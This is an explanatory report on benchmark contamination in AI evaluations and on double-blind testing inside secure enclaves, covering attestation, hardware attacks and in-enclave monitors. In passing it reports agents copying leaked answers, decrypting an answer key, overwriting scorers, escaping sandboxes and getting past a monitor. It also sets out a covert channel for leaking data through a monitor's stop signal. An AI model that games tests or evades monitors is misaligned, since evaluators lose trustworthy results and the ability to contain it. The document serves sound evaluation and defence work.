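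Changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token, can also reveal memorised answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A model reciting a long solution has many chances to choose a wrong token, and one such error can make the rest of the solution wrong.

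### Answers found during the test

A search agent may also be able to find questions that a developer can collect for training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the questions, the results contained much of the question's wording and the exact text of the correct answer.

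In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. On about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face. Dataset owners can restrict access on Hugging Face, but anyone they let in can upload an open copy. In one run, the agent worked out a wrong answer, then replaced it with the one in the dataset.

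When Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and asked the affected questions again, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added about 0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points to the whole score. That is small, but Han and colleagues say a change of 1% can alter the ranking of models on this benchmark.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives similar figures for BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. Anthropic first reported a score of 86.81% for several copies of the model working together. An improved detector then found 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so the score fell only to 86.57%.

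If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have been 85.94%. It did use this stricter method when it tested a single copy of the model, marking three such answers wrong without rerunning the questions. Rerunning them is fairer because the model might have found the answers legitimately, but it takes more computing.

A capable model may also go looking for the answers, as Claude did when it decrypted a benchmark's answer key.

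Older tests can leak much more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical and scientific questions and checked whether the material it retrieved gave away the answer:

| Benchmark | Questions | Share with the answer retrieved | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
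| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, selected questions | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Web search raised every score, but leaked answers explain only part of the increase, because searching also turns up legitimate evidence. On MedXpertQA, the score rose by 12 points even though the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions.

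Wang and colleagues' main finding is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. There, the agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those where its searches returned no sign of a benchmark, a difference of 4 points. But the two scores cover different sets of questions, and one set may be harder. The agent retrieved the answer to only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers can account for at most 2 points.

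A high leakage rate may also make little difference to a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

### How much a leak changes the score

Call the true pass rate *p*, the share of questions whose answers leak *q*, and the pass rate on leaked questions *a*. If the leaked questions are about as hard as the rest, the reported score *S* is

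*S* = (1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *a*

Suppose a model can really solve 40% of the questions, finds the answers to 10%, and gets 95% of those right. Its reported score is

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 95% = 45.5%

The leak adds *q* × (*a* − *p*), or 5.5 points. The gain grows with the share of leaked questions and shrinks as the model gets better at solving them honestly:

| True pass rate | Share of questions leaked | Reported score |
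|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 41.7% |
| 40% | 10% | 45.5% |
| 40% | 25% | 53.8% |
| 90% | 25% | 91.3% |

So leaks matter most on hard tests, where developers are most eager to show progress. They can also reverse a ranking, because a model that solves 43% of the questions without leaks would rank below one that solves 40% and finds the answers to another 10%.

An evaluator can't detect this from the score alone, because a model with a true pass rate of 45.5% and no leaks would get the same score. An evaluator who knows *q* and *a* can calculate *p* from the score, but has to get *q* from the records of the run.

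On MedMCQA, the agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers and about 85% of the others. With *q* at 24.3%, the leak would have added about 2.4 points by this calculation, assuming the leaked questions were as hard as the rest. Han and colleagues avoided this assumption by asking the same questions again with the source blocked.

### Pages planted on purpose

Deliberate planting of material by outsiders still appears mostly hypothetical. Wang and colleagues mention it only as a possible misuse of their methods, where someone posts benchmark answers online to manipulate a test of search agents. The closest real cases involve the models themselves, such as the agent that stored doctored test software in the OpenAI incident and the one that left notes on GitHub in UK AISI's test.

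A developer that wants a high score could plant the benchmark's answers on the web, and a competitor could plant false ones to lower that score. Neither would have to break into anything, as long as the agent's search tool found the page.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) suggests that bad search results can make models much less accurate than they are without search. In one experiment, the researchers gave six models a search tool that covered a fixed library of documents. They removed every document that supported the correct answers, leaving only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which resemble useful evidence but don't support the answer. On average, the models found the correct answer within four tries for 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% when they couldn't search.

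Nobody had written those documents to deceive a model, so a page made for that purpose might be more effective. But the researchers also removed the true evidence, which someone who plants a page usually can't do. Wang and colleagues saw a milder, accidental version when some websites listed a question's answer options in a different order, which at first led the agent to choose the wrong letter. The agent often corrected itself a turn or two later.

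In the earlier example, suppose false pages affect 10% of the questions and the model gets only 5% of those right. The reported score is then 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5% = 36.5%. If the test measures a dangerous ability, a score that is too low is a more serious error than one that is too high, because it might lead the developer to release a model it should have held back.

### Why controls against harm miss contamination

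A filter can make web access safer by letting a model read pages but blocking it from posting, uploading files or opening accounts. Such a filter would have protected the software maintainer in UK AISI's test, but it doesn't stop what the model reads from spoiling the evaluation, just as a Class I biosafety cabinet doesn't protect the sample inside from contamination.

Even a read-only agent can leak a secret test question by searching for its text, which sends the question to the search company.

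A monitor that looks for harm has little to detect when an agent finds a benchmark answer online. The agent searches for the subject of the question, opens a public page and reads it, as the evaluator asked it to do. Reading the page doesn't harm the website, so there is no victim to report it.

Finding contamination means reading the record of each run and judging whether the model worked out the answer or copied it. Wang and colleagues had another AI model do this, and on Medbullets it caught 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified. Outsiders can't check commercial search agents this way if the agents return only a summary and a list of links.

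Angulo and colleagues argue that the creators of a benchmark can't guarantee that it won't leak during a test, because leaks depend on the model, the tools and what is online that day. They propose that every published score come with a short statement on contamination, in which "unknown" is an acceptable entry. They don't count an instruction to avoid the answers as a control, because the evidence would then depend on whether the model being tested obeys it.

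Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types, four that arrive through training and one that the model acquires during the test. They had two outside coders examine 41 documents from companies and research papers, and none addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed, mainly about when a question applied to a document, so the more detailed counts are less reliable.

### Blocklists and frozen copies of the web

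A blocklist keeps a search agent away from sites known to hold the answers. The one Anthropic used with Humanity's Last Exam compares each web address with a list of forbidden fragments, both when the model searches and when it opens a page. The list covers all of Hugging Face and several homework-help sites, along with single pages such as a discussion thread and a few blog posts. A second model then reviews the records for leaks the blocklist missed, and people check whatever it flags.

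A blocklist removes some legitimate material, because a site that hosts a copy of the test may also host useful data. It is also never complete, because someone has to find a leak before adding it to the list, and a new copy can appear on another site the next day. After publishing its results, Anthropic found three more cases of what it called cheating on Humanity's Last Exam and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

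Han and colleagues tried a broader block, limiting searches to pages from before the benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam fell but stayed well above those without search. The drop may come partly from removing leaks and partly from removing useful newer pages, and the experiment can't separate the two. The filter also relies on each page's recorded date, so pages without one may slip through.

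Evaluators can avoid the live web by saving a fixed library of pages in advance and letting the agent search only that. Every model then searches the same material, which evaluators can inspect beforehand. *LiveBrowseComp* used such a library for its experiment, partly because live search results change and pages disappear.

A frozen copy of the web also protects the world, since no request has to leave the sandbox. It is the only remedy for leaks during a test that helps containment as much as it helps keep the result valid.

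But a frozen page keeps any answers it contained, and a library that includes the answer key will leak it to every model that searches there. Reputable sources can leak answers too. A commercial agent called Valyu appears to search restricted or curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. It leaked no answers in a sample of 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Evaluators therefore have to check the library against each test they use it for.

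Benchmark designers who use a library of saved pages have to remove pages that reproduce the test but keep the evidence from which a good researcher could work out the answer. If they deleted every page that contains an answer, the search test would be impossible. The library also needs enough other material to make the search realistic. As with packages chosen in advance, a model may fail because something it needs is missing, and saved pages can't test how well it finds current information.

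### Fresh questions and sealed exams

Neither a blocklist nor a frozen library affects what a model learned in training. One model in the *LiveBrowseComp* study correctly answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions within four tries without any search tool, so a BrowseComp score partly measures memory. The researchers don't attribute the result to contamination alone, because a model with broad general knowledge can answer some questions it has never seen.

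To fix this, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on a fact published in the previous 90 days. They took the facts from sources such as sports results, earthquake records and lists of software flaws, and left out widely reported events. Three people tried to answer each question, and the researchers dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes or if older web pages could replace the recent evidence.

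Without search, every model tested got less than 2% right. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although the two tests took people about the same effort.

The main drawback is the labour required. If all three people used the full half-hour on each surviving question, those attempts alone took about 500 hours. The questions also become outdated as developers train newer models on newer text. The benchmark is available on Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues' agents found the answers to older tests, so search agents may eventually find it too.

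Training can still spoil a benchmark's results when its questions are new or private. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical benchmark that draws on published case reports, which a model may have read even if it never saw the questions. A new maths problem can also follow a familiar pattern that the model has learned to complete without reasoning. Evaluators can check for this by changing the names and numbers in the problems and comparing the scores, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with MATH.

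Fresh questions can also expose contamination in an older test. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a study in which researchers wrote new school maths problems to match a well-known benchmark. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems.

Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam modelled on the international olympiads for school pupils:

1. The organisers publish the rules and invite people to submit tasks.
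2. A small committee selects the tasks and seals them in an encrypted archive. It publishes a digital fingerprint of the archive, so that anyone can later check that nobody changed it.
3. Developers commit to one version of their model before they know even what types of task to expect.
4. The organisers run every model with the same software and the same limits. In the illustrative rules, a model that may use tools can search only a library that the organisers supply, and they log every search.
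5. Afterwards, the organisers publish the tasks and the scoring code, so that others can check the results.

This would make all three routes harder to use. If the seal holds, developers can't train on the questions and agents can't find the answer key online. Someone who wanted to plant a misleading page wouldn't know what to write, and the page wouldn't be in the library. Committing to one version also stops a developer from testing many and publishing the best score. Cruz and Aji cite evidence that companies privately tested up to 27 versions of a model on one public leaderboard.

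The proposal moves much of the trust from the developers to the organisers, who could leak the tasks or make a mistake in the software that runs every model. Cruz and Aji recommend separating the people who choose the tasks from those who run the models, but they accept that such rules can fail. They have not yet run a trial exam.

A sealed exam can also be used only once, because publishing the tasks turns them into an ordinary public benchmark. That makes it expensive to have many questions, and a small exam gives a less precise score. With 100 questions and a true pass rate of 40%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is

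√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

This is almost as large as the 5.5 points that leaks added in the earlier example. A small sealed exam may therefore replace a bias with a similar amount of chance variation. It may also favour models that are good at the few skills it covers.

Isolation is weakest when a developer won't hand over its model. Cruz and Aji would let such a developer keep the model on its own machines and receive the questions there. They would report those results separately, because the organisers couldn't see whether the developer changed the model or gave it hidden tools. The developer could also keep a copy of the questions. Double-blind evaluation uses enclaves to reduce that risk.

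## Double-blind evaluation: sealing the test against the people who run it

A developer that runs an outsider's test on its own machines can read every question. It may then train on the questions deliberately, or an employee may copy a log containing them into the training data without noticing. Evaluators could avoid this by getting the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and running the test themselves. But they might leak the weights, and anyone who obtained them could use the model without its safeguards.

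In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers and rely on a contract or a promise not to keep logs. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation, argues that developers and evaluators both need privacy, and that current methods protect the evaluator's especially poorly.

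In a double-blind evaluation, the model is tested inside an enclave so that the developer can't read the questions and the evaluator can't read the weights.

### How attestation works

Before sending secrets to an enclave in someone else's building, the owner of those secrets needs to know that the enclave is genuine and what software it is running. Attestation provides a signed statement of both, and the signature depends on secrets in the chip.

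The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor. The chip uses these to derive a private key, which it uses to sign statements, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer vouches for the public key by publishing a certificate. A valid signature therefore shows that a statement came from a genuine chip, as long as the secrets have never leaked.

The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate, temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. Someone who removes a disk or a memory module should find only scrambled data.

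Encryption doesn't tell the user what the software inside will do with the data, so the machine also measures that software. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The machine loads the software in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, and each layer measures the next before handing over control. A common way to combine the fingerprints is

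new measurement = *H*(old measurement, next layer)

where *H* is the hash function. A tampered operating system can't hide itself, because the layer below has already measured it. The chip signs the measurements and puts them in an attestation report.

A measurement alone shows only that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software. To identify that software, the user needs a reproducible build, one in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical program and therefore the same measurement. Users who can't compile it themselves can rely on someone else's build. If the enclave's operator has substituted different software, one honest person can expose the substitution by rebuilding the program and publishing the mismatch.

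Each party then checks the report before sending anything:

- The signature must trace back to the manufacturer.
- The report must include a random number that the party has just supplied, which rules out an old report.
- The measurements must match the expected ones.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The party uses this key to set up an encrypted connection to that enclave.

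The manufacturer keeps the code for the lowest layers of firmware secret, so outsiders can't rebuild them and must still take them on trust. Trask and colleagues accept this because the user already trusts the manufacturer's keys, and because every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard to target one of them. They think a cloud company could cheat only by colluding with the manufacturer.

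### From one customer to two

Attestation was designed to protect a customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind evaluation has two customers who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires can agree on a short public program that compares their balances, reports which is larger, and deletes both. Each checks that the enclave is running that program before sending their balance.

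An evaluation is harder because the two sides can't read all of each other's code. The software that runs the model may contain the developer's trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading method. But hidden code could copy the questions or the weights out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues solve this by breaking the hidden code into operations so simple that they reveal nothing confidential. Everyone knows how to add two arrays of numbers, though the order in which a model performs thousands of such steps may be secret. The code's owner blacks out the confidential parts, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that those parts use only operations from an agreed list. No operation on the list can send data over the network, so the other side can approve code it can't read.

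The procedure uses PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, and has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave, perhaps on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. This host can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
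3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation report and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code must fit together closely, each party can supply a mock model or benchmark for the other to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with the confidential parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with confirmation that the blacked-out parts keep to the agreed list, and approves it.
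7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both parties, as they chose when they submitted the code.

The secret material is already in the enclave when the parties review the code in step 6, but the code can't run until both have approved it.

### The Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), that it had used the method on its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with questions about hazards such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them.

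The enclave ran on one Google Cloud machine. Its Intel processor used Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine, and its NVIDIA H100 graphics processor had a similar protected mode. AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the responses. Its staff graded the responses outside the enclave, so there was no automatic scorer for the model to tamper with.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private questions, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see either evaluator's questions or the responses.

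Nobody published a safety score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence and took no payment for the work, though AVERI accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

The pilot shows that organisations can carry out the procedure with material they really want to protect, but it doesn't measure how safe Gemini is. Trask and colleagues also describe no attempt to extract the questions or the weights from the enclave, whereas a biosafety cabinet has to pass a test in which someone releases spores.

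The earlier trial had much less to protect. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI that used public stand-ins for both sides' secrets:

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Questions | Five rows of a biology dataset | Unused AILuminate questions, then Singapore's own |
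| Processor protection | AMD's SEV-SNP | Intel's TDX |
| Cloud | Microsoft's | Google's |
| Could both sides inspect all the evaluation code? | Yes | No |

The 2024 pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The rest was spent preparing and approving the computation. In 2026 the main bottleneck was still people, who had to negotiate legal agreements and review code. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they took that figure from NVIDIA and did not measure it themselves.

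### Where the pilot relied on Google

The Gemini pilot fell short of the full design in several ways. Rewriting the model's software to use only openly published operations would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's code went uninspected. AVERI knowingly accepted this, though that code is where a dishonest developer would hide an instruction to copy the questions.

The operating system's builds weren't fully reproducible either. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can produce an identical copy.

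Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, so it was the party that shouldn't see the questions. The general argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud company is a separate party with little reason to cheat.

None of this suggests that Google looked. The enclave also greatly reduces the risk that someone adds the questions to the training data by accident, because they never enter an ordinary log. It protects less well against a developer determined to get them. Running the test in another company's cloud would help, as would having an independent service check the attestation.

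Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one graphics processor, but the largest models need many. The 2024 report warns that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about a model. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, and a list of permitted operations doesn't close it.

### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is only as reliable as the chip behind it, and researchers broke several versions in 2026. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) spent less than $1,000 to build a device that sits between a processor and its memory. Intel's encryption always gives the same output for the same data at the same memory address, and the repeated patterns revealed enough to extract an attestation key from a fully updated machine. The key let them sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running programs with no protection.

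In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to make a processor keep reading old data after it should have changed. The attack works because the encryption scrambles data but does not check that it is current. On Intel TDX, the technology in the Gemini pilot, this let them give a rogue virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and the hardware produced a valid report for it. An attacker needs control of the host's software and brief physical access, which a technician at the data centre might have.

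AMD's equivalent, used in the 2024 pilot, has similar problems. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that needs no added hardware inside the memory system and can forge attestation reports. The attacker must control the machine's start-up software and hypervisor, as a cloud operator does. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack opened a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and AMD planned to send server makers a platform update in December. The second attack, Skyfall, recovered a disk-encryption key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's first SEV-SNP chips derive their attestation keys.

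The connection to the enclave can fail too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research in which a client checked a genuine machine, then sent its encrypted data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. SC Media doesn't name PySyft among the affected systems, but an evaluator should want to see PySyft tested.

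Most of these attacks would be hard for a stranger and much easier for whoever runs the data centre. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their products protect against, so Chuang and colleagues warn that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". An evaluator that uses the developer's cloud must therefore still trust the developer, at least not to tamper with the servers.

Moving the enclave to the evaluator's building would only reverse the problem, since the evaluator could then attack the hardware to steal the weights. A data centre that neither side controls is a better choice. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only particular processors known to be in secure places.

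### Who can watch a sealed run

An enclave that hides a run from the operator also hides any misconduct by the model. After the summer's incidents, investigators learned what had happened mainly by reading transcripts of the runs. A transcript normally includes the test question or reveals it, so a developer that can read transcripts for safety can also copy the questions.

This hardly mattered in the Gemini pilot, where the model answered questions and only AVERI saw the answers. But Isaac and colleagues expect the method to be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and government evaluations. In a cybersecurity test, an agent may run commands for hours.

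A hacking agent doesn't fit the seven steps well, because the parties are supposed to approve all the code before it runs and the agent writes new code as it goes. They would instead have to approve a sandbox inside the enclave and run the agent's code there under fixed limits, much as Ryoan sandboxes an untrusted program within an enclave.

The host can still contain the agent without seeing it. For example, it can block all network traffic except the encrypted connections to the two parties. It can also switch the enclave off, but it has little information for deciding when, because it may see only a busy processor whether the agent is working on the task or rewriting the scorer.

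A developer that hosts the test but can't see the answers can't easily tell when the model is doing badly and stop the run for that reason. The parties should still record every shutdown, since the developer might guess how the model is doing from the running time.

The evaluator could monitor the run instead, because it already knows the questions. The enclave would have to send it the model's actions during the run, not just the result at the end. Seeing the model's reasoning would also help, but it may reveal the developer's methods. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, sees bulk access to raw reasoning as a risk to developers' intellectual property. The evaluator would also need the off switch, which only the host has under the procedure. A neutral host could agree to stop the run whenever either side asks.

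### Whether attestation could stop a model

Trask and colleagues suggest that attestation might one day help contain advanced models. They speculate that if a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox or the software running the test, the enclave's hash would no longer match and "the instance would immediately come to a halt".

The attestation they describe wouldn't do this on its own, because it measures each layer of software only as it loads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a related design for safety benchmarks, the measurements cover the firmware and the enclave's starting image. Trask and colleagues warn that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave has issued its signed hash. A model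 might also find a way to do this.

Stopping the model would require a separate program, which the model can't reach, that keeps measuring the important files during the run and ends the run if one changes. The weights would need their own measurement, because in the pilot Google sent them into the enclave during start-up. This seems feasible, since *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions.

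The program couldn't measure everything. An agent in a hacking test creates and edits files all the time, so a fingerprint of the whole machine would change at its first command. The check would have to cover only things that should stay fixed, such as the weights, the scorer and the network rules. Even then it would miss most of the failures in the earlier cases:

| What the model does | Would the check stop it? |
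|---|---|
| Overwrites the scorer | Yes, if the scorer is among the measured files |
| Reads the answer in a project's git history | No, because nothing changes |
| Uses an internet connection that someone left open | No, because the network rules stay the same |
| Sends malicious code to a stranger through a permitted website | No, because the sandbox stays the same |
| Takes over a shared package service | Only if the check also covers that service |

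Attestation before the run has the more modest use of proving that the enclave loaded the configuration both sides approved. But an approved configuration can still be wrong. In Anthropic's tests with Irregular, a matching fingerprint would have shown only that the environment was the one they meant to use, not that it was offline.

### A monitor inside the enclave

The two sides could instead agree on a monitor, inspect its code in step 6 and run it inside the enclave. The monitor could read the questions and the model's reasoning and actions without showing them to either side. If it detected an attempt to escape or to alter the scorer, it could block the action and end the run.

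*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes something similar. On a machine with an H100 in its protected mode, a separate AI model, Qwen3-8B, monitors three other models that work with several parties' private text. The designers chose a monitor from a different vendor to avoid bias. They tested the system on tasks such as answering questions about documents, so their results show that such a monitor can run in an enclave, but not that it could control a hacking agent.

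A monitor has to tell people outside when it stops a run, and a dishonest developer might try to use that message to smuggle out a question. Suppose the only message is "stopped", and the monitor can send it at the end of any minute of a 30-hour run. There are 1,800 possible times, plus the possibility that it never sends the message, so the message can carry at most

log₂ 1,801 ≈ 10.8 bits

That is less than two characters of ordinary text. A thousand runs could carry about 1,350 characters, enough for a few short questions. The monitor could cut the limit to about 5 bits a run by stopping the model immediately but reporting the stop only on the hour. The enclave would have to keep the processor busy until then, or the host could detect when the model stopped.

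So an alarm can be almost compatible with secrecy. An explanation of what an agent did is harder to keep compatible, because investigators will want the agent's record. The evaluator can read it without exposing the questions, but if the agent has harmed someone outside the sandbox, the developer's engineers may need it too. The parties should agree beforehand on when to unseal a record, and accept that the evaluator may have to retire the questions in it.

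The monitor may also miss things, as one of Anthropic's did with Mythos 5. Staff can study such a failure in an ordinary evaluation and improve the monitor, but in a sealed one the developer may never learn that its model got past the monitor, and the evaluator will learn it only from the decrypted record. Neither pilot included a monitor of this kind. Until someone has tested one against a capable agent, the host should keep the enclave off the open internet.
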